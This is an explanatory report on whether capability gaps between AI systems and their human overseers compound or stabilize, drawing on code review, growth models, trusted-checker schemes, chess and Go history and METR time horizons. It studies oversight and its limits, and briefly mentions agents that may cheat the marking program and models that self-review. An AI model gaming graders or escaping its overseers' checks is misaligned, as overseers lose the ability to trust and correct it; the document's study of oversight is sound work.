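# Do capability gaps between AI systems and their human overseers compound or stabilize?

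## What the gap is and how it could grow or hold steady

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, an agreed standard or the law calls for it. AI companies depend on oversight when they train a model, because somebody has to decide which of its answers were good. Their customers depend on it when they use the model. The *overseer* is the person or group that must judge an AI system's work and can correct or stop it.

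Overseeing an AI system is manageable while the overseer knows the work better than the system does and has time to check all of it. AI systems are improving fast enough to put both conditions in doubt, and people are not improving nearly as fast. The gap might therefore keep widening, perhaps at an increasing rate. It might also level off, particularly if overseers can use some AI systems to check others. Working out which will happen requires both evidence and a little arithmetic.

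### Approving code that an agent wrote

For example, a software engineer's team might use a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks with little supervision. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the team's shared code, and the engineer has to approve it, reject it or send it back. The thousand-line change adds refunds to an online shop. If she approves it and it is wrong, the shop pays out money it doesn't owe.

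Code review used to work because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, which *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls "a happy accident of relative speed". By reading each other's changes, engineers also learned how the whole system fitted together. Osmani reads no faster than before, but an agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than he takes to read a paragraph.

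Saying that the agent has "outrun" the engineer could refer to any of three gaps. The *skill gap* is how much better the agent does the task than she would do it alone. If she could have written equally good refund code in two days, the agent is only faster, and there is no skill gap. The *checking gap* is how far she falls short of reliably telling the agent's good work from its bad work. A reviewer who approves everything or rejects everything has the largest possible checking gap, however much they know about refunds. The *volume gap* is how much more work the agent produces than she has time to check.

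*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) gives some numbers on the last two, from a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. The confidence figure is also only a rough guide to the checking gap, since a reviewer can feel sure of a change and still miss a bug in it.

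Counts of actual code are better evidence on volume. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over about a year at Meta, lines of code per change rose by 106% and changes per developer rose by 51%. Multiplied together, these increases mean each developer was generating roughly three times as much code for somebody to read, assuming both averages describe the same sort of change. The share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell over the same period.

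### One gap can grow while another shrinks

The gaps are only loosely linked, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose last year's agent sent the engineer 100 changes a month, of which 10 were faulty, and she caught 6. This year's agent also sends 100, with only 4 faulty, but the remaining faults are subtle and she catches 1. Her catch rate has dropped from 60% to 25%, so the checking gap has widened a lot. Yet the shop is slightly safer, because 3 faulty changes now reach it each month instead of 4.

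If the same agent sends 500 changes a month, with the same proportion of faults, and the engineer still has time to review only 100, then 20 changes are faulty. She sees 4 of them and catches 1, so 19 get through. The agent's skill and her ability to spot bugs have not changed, so the increase in missed faults comes entirely from the volume gap.

The skill gap can also be large when there is no checking gap. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a large network exactly once can take an impossibly long time, but anyone can verify a proposed trip by following it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use this as their standard example of a task that is hard to do and easy to check. If an AI system found such trips in networks far too large for humans to solve, its overseers could still check them.

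*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which examines AI companies' use of AI in their own research, proposes a single measure, the "oversight gap", defined as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. The paper lists factors that could widen or narrow this gap. It could widen because agents produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people do, their results may rest on mathematics nobody on the team knows, and researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It could narrow because agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a colleague's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Automation also frees up researchers' time for review, although they may spend it on building more capable systems instead.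 Even a company that can oversee its agents properly may decide not to pay for it.

The single measure works for judging whether a company is in trouble, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, because different gaps need different remedies. Hiring five more reviewers helps with a volume gap but not with a bug that none of them can see.

### Help for the overseer

Few overseers work without tools. An *assisted overseer* is an overseer together with the tools used for checking, including other AI systems. Osmani, for example, has coding agents sort batches of incoming pull requests, and he says they are his best way to keep up with the code that similar agents write.

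*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a less encouraging result, based on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the worst queues may be the ones that turned to AI review, so the result doesn't show that AI review has no effect. But the tools plainly had not eliminated the problem. The strategies that developers rated most useful were more organisational: giving review proper time and resources, making authors do more of the work before they submit, and saving reviewers' attention for the concerns that matter most.

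*Scalable oversight* means supervising systems that outperform the supervisor, usually with AI help. A survey of open problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), describes the aim as evaluation that keeps working after models reach roughly human-level performance. The AI that helps the supervisor also needs checking. In the experiments reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), participants answered questions about a story with a chatbot's help. Their instructions advised them to search the text to check that the chatbot's quotations were real, and to reset the chatbot from time to time, because after making a mistake it tended to give later answers that were consistent with the mistake.

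*Scaffolding* is the software around a model, such as tools, memory, repeated attempts and helper agents, that makes the model more capable without retraining it. It can strengthen either the system under review or the system doing the reviewing, so it can widen or narrow the gap within days.

### Separate growth

The simplest model treats the AI system and the overseer as two runners who take no notice of each other. Let A be the AI system's level at some task and H the overseer's, on a scale where ratios make sense. The usual choice is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Write g for the natural logarithm of A/H. If A grows at a constant rate a, and H at a constant rate h, then after a time t

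g(t) = g(0) + (a − h) × t

and the log gap changes at the rate a − h. It rises in a straight line if the AI system improves faster, stays put if the rates match, and falls if the overseer is the faster learner.

A quantity that grows at a constant rate a doubles in a constant time D, its *doubling time*, with a = ln 2 / D. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months; from 2019 to early 2025 it was closer to seven. If the overseer does not improve, a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies the ratio by ten every year. If the overseer gets 10% better each year, which would be impressive for an experienced professional, the ratio still grows about ninefold. With a seven-month doubling time the figures are 3.3 and 3.0, so human learning makes little difference at either speed.

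A gap is *compounding* when it widens faster as it grows, because each advance speeds the next or weakens the overseer. Separate growth isn't compounding in this sense, even though it looks like an explosion when plotted in ordinary units, because the tenth doubling takes exactly as long as the first. When a gap is compounding, its doubling time keeps getting shorter, so the log gap bends upward. A gap is *stabilizing* when it stops growing, whether or not it ever closes.

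### Feedback

The two runners may affect each other after all. The easiest way to write this down is to let the growth rate of the log gap depend on the log gap itself:

dg/dt = r + k × g

Here r is the starting value of a − h, and k is the strength of the feedback. If the gap g starts at zero (parity), the solution is g(t) = (r/k) × (e^(kt) − 1). The sign of k determines whether the gap compounds or stabilizes. For example, suppose the ratio A/H starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every seven months.

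| Feedback | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 2 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 3.3 | 11 | Grows at a steady rate |
| Positive (k = 0.05 a month) | 5.1 | 99 | Grows faster and faster |
| Negative (k = −0.05 a month) | 2.4 | 4.0 | Levels off near 7.2 |

A k of 0.05 is a moderate value, meaning that each doubling of the gap adds about a third of the original growth rate. After one year, the rows with no feedback and with positive feedback are still similar, and would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. After two years, they differ by a factor of nine. Detecting early whether a gap is compounding therefore requires looking at what is driving it as well as how it has grown.

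One way k can be positive is if the AI's growth rate a rises with AI capability, because AI systems do some of the research that produces their successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Progress accelerates only if the loop as a whole is strong enough with computing power held fixed. Davidson most doubts the link from labour to effort, since researchers have to test their ideas on computer chips and extra labour may just sit idle until chips are free. He thinks the evidence favours acceleration but doesn't settle the question.

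Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which slows the loop. The boost from AI therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra still expects that the process could compound extremely quickly, but the fact that AI has sped up research isn't enough to show that research will keep speeding up.

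The other way to get a positive k is for h to fall. The engineer who approves refund code without having written any for a year is slowly getting worse at judging it. Chan and colleagues list this loss of ground-level understanding among the things that widen their oversight gap. Osmani's remark that engineers learn the system by reading each other's changes suggests that they would lose this understanding by reading fewer of them. With enough of this loss, h could turn negative, and the gap would grow even if AI progress stopped.

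A negative k could arise if discoveries get harder to find faster than AI can make up for it, or if each improvement in AI also improves the overseer's tools, so that h rises along with a.

### A trusted checker some months behind

That last possibility has a limiting case. Suppose the overseer never faces the newest AI system alone. She works with the most recent generation that she has tested and found trustworthy, and this checker is L months older than the system under review. If capability doubles every D months, the new system is ahead of the checker by a factor of

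2^(L/D)

This formula does not depend on the date. Both systems move up the same curve a constant number of months apart, so the gap stays at a fixed ratio however capable they become. The figures below are illustrative and were not measured on any real checker.

| Age of the trusted checker | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
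| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

A six-month lag looks comfortable at the older pace of progress but much less so at the newer one. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, the overseer has to cut the lag from six months to about three to hold the ratio at 1.8, which means doing the same testing in half the time. If testing takes as long as before, the ratio rises, and it rises further if newer systems are harder to test and the lag (L) grows. The gap stays stable at 2^(L/D) only while L/D is constant, so feedback can still widen it by lengthening the lag or shortening the doubling time (D).

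Scaffolding can offset some of the overseer's lag. Tools that double the length of task the checker can handle would make up for one doubling time, or 3.6 months of lag at the current pace, and would reduce the 3.2 to 1.6. The advantage disappears if the new system has the same tools.

Here the assisted overseer's shortfall holds steady, but the engineer's own skill gap, measured without her tools, keeps growing exactly as it does under separate growth. She keeps up by doing a smaller and smaller share of the checking herself.

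The doubling time behind these ratios is reasonably reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the time-horizon data of METR, the AI evaluation group that Kinniment and colleagues belong to, allowing for uncertainty in how long the human comparison workers took. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would put the ratio between about 2.9 and 3.6 for a six-month lag, instead of 3.2, and between about 8 and 13 for a twelve-month lag, instead of 10. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the ratios, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another.

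These ratios are hard to interpret, because a system that finishes tasks ten times as long is not ten times as intelligent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The same ratio of 3.2 could be a trivial lead or a serious one, depending on where on the scale it occurs.

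Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability supports statements about how much better one system is than another. If equal increases in time horizon meant equal increases in capability, the single update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would count as a larger advance than everything that came before it. He also compares time horizons, which rise steeply and exponentially, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number and rises in a nearly straight line. He concludes that the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different vertical axes. If he is right, and the argument is hard to fault, then the claim that the gap is compounding is incomplete unless it names the measure. The objection doesn't apply to rankings, or to quantities that are meaningful by themselves, such as the share of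 faulty changes a reviewer catches or the number of changes waiting in a queue. That is one reason to care more about the checking and volume gaps than about the skill gap.

### Where the idea of a trusted checker comes from

The lag model draws on two research proposals from 2018, although neither gives a lag in months. The earlier one, iterated amplification, comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A human expert receives a question that is too hard to answer alone. She breaks it into smaller questions, passes these to copies of the current AI system, and combines their answers into one. The system then trains on the combined answers until it can produce them by itself, and the expert repeats the process with the improved version. The method works only if a person with several copies does better than a single copy, but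 even a 10% improvement from ten copies working together gives the system something to learn from.

This suggests that an overseer might compensate for a checker that is behind by a factor of 3.2 by using more of it. The overseer can run many copies of the older system and give each one plenty of time to check a small piece of the newer system's work.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert. In one, the system had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. The program split the question in half, asking where the item lands after half the shuffles and then asking again from there. The system learned all five tasks nearly as fast as it did when trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question,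 while direct training used tens of millions of worked examples. Accuracy fell a little with each extra layer of splitting, which hints at how errors can multiply along a chain of overseers. The result is encouraging about the stability of the training, but the researchers acknowledge that it offers no evidence on whether people can split up messy real work, such as judging the design of a transit system.

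The other proposal, recursive reward modeling, uses AI to help with judging instead of answering. In ordinary reward modeling, a user rates an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to score well with the reward model. Leike and colleagues propose doing this in rounds. The user trains a first agent with her unaided ratings. That agent then helps her rate a second, more capable one, the second helps with a third, and so on. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to rate them is slow, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and each of those jobs is narrower than writing the book. Together, the helpers have to check every aspect of the work, because the new agent may push any unchecked aspect in an arbitrary direction.

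Both proposals and the lag model depend on each generation being trustworthy before it serves as a checker. Leike and colleagues compare the argument to a mathematical proof by induction. If the first agent is sound, and each sound agent reliably yields another, then all of them are sound. One unsound agent compromises every later one, and they leave open whether small mistakes in one round grow or fade in the next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the human and her current AI helper inspect the model whenever it changes. The time these inspections take is a large part of L.

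An organisation can cut L to zero by letting the newest system check its own work, and 47% of the respondents in Kerner's article say that theirs does. This lowers the ratio to 1, but nobody has established that the checker deserves trust, and it is likely to miss whatever it missed while writing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* raises a problem that remains even after careful testing. An AI system that has passed all this supervision may do something that looks wrong to the human in charge. She then has to decide whether to stop it without knowing whether it is misbehaving or she can no longer follow what it is doing.

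The lag model also works only if checking is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues assume this is true "for many tasks we want to solve" and cite the wide belief among computer scientists that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. They admit exceptions, such as tasks where the whole output is a yes or a no, and judging the answer may be as hard as working it out. For these they propose requiring an explanation along with the answer, arguing that following an explanation is typically easier than inventing one.

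The size of the lag determines how much easier it must be to check work than to do it. Suppose that checking a piece of work is like doing a task that is a fraction c as long. A checker behind by a factor of 1.8 can cope if c is below about 0.55. At 3.2 the limit is 0.31, and at 10 it is 0.1, so a week of skilled work would have to be checkable in half a day. Real limits are tighter, because a time horizon usually marks the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and a checker that is right only half the time is useless. For the round trip through a network, c is close to zero, and even a very old checker would do. For the refund code, c might be a third or a half, or close to 1 if the only way to be sure is to rebuild the feature and compare. c probably matters more than L, and far fewer people have tried to measure it.

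Telling which of these models fits a real case, such as a grandmaster facing a chess engine or a doctor reading scans with AI help, depends on three questions. The first is which gap changed, since a measurement of skill may not cover checking or volume. The second is how fast it changed and on what scale, because the same data can look like a straight line on one scale and a runaway curve on another. The third is whether the change came from faster machines, people out of practice, better tools for the overseer, or a kind of work in which mistakes are easy to see.

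## Chess and Go: decades of people facing stronger machines

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. People still play both games seriously and keep careful records, so chess and Go show what happens to a skill gap long after machines take the lead. Conditions for learning from a stronger machine are also close to ideal in both games, because any professional can practise against a superhuman opponent at any hour and every game ends with an undisputed result.

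### How far ahead the engines are

A chess player's Elo rating rises after better results than expected against rated opponents and falls after worse ones. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the opponent's rating is d points higher, a player should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, so a deficit of 400 means one point in eleven games. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives Kasparov's peak rating as 2851 and has Magnus Carlsen at 2882 in May 2014. Carlsen was still number one in March 2026, with 2840, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). For chess programs, known as engines, the longest series comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which played them against each other on ordinary hardware from 1984 to 2023.

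| Year | Best human | Best engine on the list | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kasparov, 2851 | Chess Tiger, 2594 | 81% |
| 2014 | Carlsen, 2882 | Komodo, 3295 | 8% |
| 2026 | Carlsen, 2840 | Stockfish, about 3650 | 0.9% |

The 2026 engine rating comes from a different group of testers, CCRL, because the Swedish list had ended by then. Deep Blue is missing from the table because it ran on special hardware that nobody else could get. Two years after Deep Blue beat him, Kasparov would still have been a heavy favourite against any program on sale.

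Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, found that publicly available engines reached the ratings of the best humans between 2002 and 2006. They put Stockfish's chance of beating Carlsen at 99.9%, based on a 700-point lead. But the Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of about 98%, and Carlsen's remaining 2% could come from draws.

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 120 points added to the gap doubles the ratio of the stronger side's score to the weaker side's. Steady yearly gains therefore match the model of separate growth, while compounding would produce larger gains each year. Chess engines' gains shrank instead. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 61 points a year from 1984 to 2000, by 48 a year from 2000 to 2020, and by only 13 points in total over the next three years. The best human rating hardly moved after 1999. The rating gap therefore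 grew for decades and then nearly stopped growing, even though people had not caught up.

One likely reason is that chess has a ceiling. Regan notes that nearly everyone believes perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. Engines that almost never lose to each other can't gain many rating points, however much they improve.

A rating of 2840 on a human list and one of 3650 on an engine list are not quite on the same scale, though all these comparisons treat them as if they were. An Elo rating measures strength only relative to other players in the same pool, and humans and engines almost never play each other. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, describes how SSDF tied its list to human ratings. Until 2000 the only anchor was a set of 337 tournament games against Swedish players, all from 1987 to 1991. SSDF then looked at about 100 more recent games between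 engines and humans, concluded that its ratings were about 100 points too high, and lowered them all by that amount. The humans in those games had an average rating below 2400, so even the correction provided little evidence about how engines compared with world champions.

Engine testers no longer treat engine and human ratings as the same scale. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, for two variants of chess that shuffle the starting position. Pohl (2026), who runs his own tests, calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines can no longer be given realistic ratings on the human scale. If the 2026 engine rating in the table were wrong by the same 264 points in either direction, Carlsen's expected score would be between 0.2% and 4%, and he would still lose the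 match.

The mismatch mattered more when the two sides were close. In November 2003 Sonas argued that the top grandmasters and the top computers were evenly matched, with no compelling evidence that computers would soon pull ahead. Engines were gaining about 70 points a year against other engines, but their results against humans had improved by only 62 points in three years. Players rated 2550 or above were doing as well against computers as they had five years earlier, because people were learning how to play against them. (Practice couldn't fix everything: in long matches the computer did better as the games went by, probably because the human was getting tired.)

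By the end of 2006, programs on ordinary desktop computers had won decisive matches against top players, including the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. The Kramnik match was the last major one between a top player and a program. Sonas was right that the engine ratings were misleading, but five years of level results had shown no sign of these wins.

### Playing with the engine instead of against it

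Kasparov responded to losing by pairing human players with engines. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer, a format he called advanced chess. Freestyle chess later let people enter as teams, use any hardware they liked, or leave a machine to play by itself. A freestyle player's job is close to that of an assisted overseer, since the engines propose moves and the human decides which to trust.

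The most famous result came in June 2005, when two amateurs using three computers won a freestyle chess tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. In their *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen lists a master's degree in statistics and a job in databases. Machines alone did badly. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the two Hydra computers, which had 16 and 32 processors and purpose-built chess hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals.

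The best desktop engine on the Swedish list that year had a rating of 2808. If the two rating scales are treated as equivalent, Cramton's expected score against it was about one point in 640 games. Someone that much weaker than an engine could apparently still add something to its play. This is *complementarity*, meaning that a human and an AI system together judge better than either does alone.

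Kasparov concluded that the process for working with a machine mattered most. By his account, a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful machine alone, or a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *The Rise and Fall*, a later account of the period, describes how the humans contributed, for example by steering the game towards openings that suited their engines and choosing between engines when they disagreed.

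One knockout tournament is weak evidence for this. The teams had different hardware, and nobody entered the winners' three computers on their own, so we can't tell how much the two men contributed.

By 2007 the evidence was already mixed. A 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of that June's freestyle tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). But Vasik Rajlich also wrote Rybka, the top engine on the Swedish rating list, so the win may owe as much to his knowledge of the engine as to the couple's decisions to overrule it.

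An engine called Zor won a 2017 freestyle tournament, and the best team that included a human came third. Kasparov still maintained that year that the right operator with an engine could outperform the strongest machine. Results from correspondence chess make that hard to believe. Players have days for each move and may use engines, and the first 126 games to finish in the world championship that began in 2022 were all draws. If some operators added more than others, one would expect them to win occasionally. The draws could also mean that engines now play so close to perfectly that neither a human nor another machine could add much. Humans seem to have stopped contributing anything useful at some point between 2007 and 2017, but there were too few tournaments to date the change more precisely.

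### What happened to human skill

Chess players may have improved even though their ratings stayed flat, because ratings don't go up when everyone gets better together. Bilalić and colleagues got around this problem by comparing more than 11.6 million moves with the choices of a modern engine. The moves came from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players of each year, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65.

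Top players improved by only about 2% from the mid-1990s to 2010, while the best engine on the Swedish list gained around 900 points. An earlier study, which looked only at world champions and their opponents, had found that the share of moves matching the engine's choice rose by over 8% in the same period. The best young players improved suddenly around 1999, when strong engines and online game databases became widely available. Bobby Fischer set the record for youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15 years and 6 months, and held it until 1991, but by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Computers seem to have helped people reach the top level sooner without raising that level much.

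Bilalić and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.75 between the best engine's rating and the accuracy of the top 20 players. That isn't strong evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over 36 years will correlate.

In late 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a new kind of engine that learned chess by playing against itself. It made no visible difference to the quality of top players' moves. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero", began sacrificing pieces more freely and went 125 games without a loss, but his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than at his peak around 2012.

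Go professionals responded much more strongly. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the winning chance after KataGo's preferred move and the winning chance after the human's. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97. The study looked only at the first 60 moves of each game.

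The scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's win. Ordinary moves improved by an average of 0.6 points. Novel moves, meaning the first in each game to create a sequence not already on record, improved by 1.1 points. This narrowed the average gap between novel moves and other moves from 0.6 points to 0.1, with novel moves still slightly worse.

Each player makes 30 of those 60 moves. If the gain of 0.6 percentage points per move simply adds up, which is only roughly true of winning chances, then by move 60 a professional playing at the new standard would have about a 68% chance of beating one playing at the old standard.

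Memorising the program's moves probably explains some of the players' improvement, but they also seem to have gained some understanding. When Shin and colleagues excluded the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's line.

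A natural experiment adds to the evidence from timing, which can't prove by itself that AI was responsible. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Korean Go players who had no access to the new programs during military service didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. They also summarise work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play started to rise after a strong free program came out in early 2017. Quality levelled off less than two years later at about two percentage points above the old standard, and younger players gained the most.

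### Whether the gap narrowed

Shin and colleagues scored every move with the same program, so the rising scores mean that professionals moved closer to a fixed target. Meanwhile, the programs kept improving. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11, a lead of about 360 Elo points. The earlier version had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 a few months before. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's is 5,185. At those ratings, the highest-rated human ever would win about one game in 1,600.

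In the growth models, h is the overseer's rate of improvement. Here it jumped for about two years and then fell back towards zero. A single jump can delay the growth of a gap but can't stop it. Better programs did make better players, which is the kind of negative feedback that could stabilize a gap, but the effect was far too weak to keep people level with the programs.

People might learn more if someone taught them deliberately. Chess players normally ask an engine about positions that already look interesting, which leaves out ideas humans have never thought to ask about. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero for such ideas. They took positions where an older and a newer version of the program preferred different moves, and compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with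 lines it had considered and rejected. From each comparison they extracted a direction in the program's internal activity that distinguished the chosen line from the rejected ones, and treated that direction as a candidate concept.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could account for those concepts just as well.

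Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The displaced pawn later makes a queen sacrifice possible, though the detour looks pointless at first.

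Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. The player with the lowest starting score went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the player with the highest went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least about 0.3 for this mix of results. The gain is probably still statistically significant with the larger error, but not by a wide margin.

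The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from the grandmasters realising that they should look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, which seems right. A harder problem for applying the result to oversight is that an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters learned to agree with the program more often, but an overseer also has to notice when the program is wrong.

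### From the board to oversight

People can tell that AlphaGo won without understanding its moves, because the rules are fixed and the winner is obvious. At the level of whole games, then, there is an enormous skill gap but no checking gap. Clear results also make it safe to use engines to check other play. A spectator with Stockfish on a phone can point out a world champion's mistakes, and has good reason to trust it, because the results of many thousands of games show how strong engines are. The refund code from the earlier example, by contrast, never gets a final score, so the shop might lose money for months before anyone connects the losses to the change.

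Single moves are a better comparison for most oversight, because an overseer usually has to approve a step before seeing its result. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee, its 37th move astonished both him and the commentators. The move turned out to be brilliant, but an expert who had to approve or veto it on the spot, without another strong program to consult, would have had little basis for judging it and could reasonably have made the mistake of vetoing it. Approving every move wouldn't be safe either, since researchers later found that superhuman Go programs had blind spots that people could exploit.

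The gains in human skill probably transfer least well. Go players had free access to a superhuman teacher that gave instant feedback on every move. They also still had to play tournament games unaided, whereas a doctor or programmer can hand over the work and lose skill. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. If the best conditions produced two years of rapid learning and then a plateau, a company shouldn't count on its reviewers learning fast enough to keep up by themselves.

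## The length of tasks AI agents can finish, 2019 to 2026

METR's time horizons measure the skill gap between AI agents and programmers in working time, since programmers have no Elo ratings and can't play agents in a game with a clear winner. Unlike chess eng ratings, time horizons stay tied to human performance, because people attempt most of the same tasks as the agents.

### How METR measures a time horizon

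METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which one very slow attempt doesn't raise much. According to Fithian, METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. The agent tries every task six times, and human reviewers check any run in which it may have cheated the marking program.

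The next step is to fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. METR's original formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the right-hand side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds of success are four to one, so the right-hand side equals ln 4 and t = 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

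*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025: a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56, so doubling a task's length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. Its chance of finishing a task of four and a half hours would be 36%.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer can't use the horizon to predict which of these groups a new task will fall into. She might also prefer a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

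Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon also isn't the time an agent spends working. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An engineer who has maintained the shop's refund system for years would finish many "two-hour" tasks in less time.

### Seven years of results

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
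|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Best model at the time | March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
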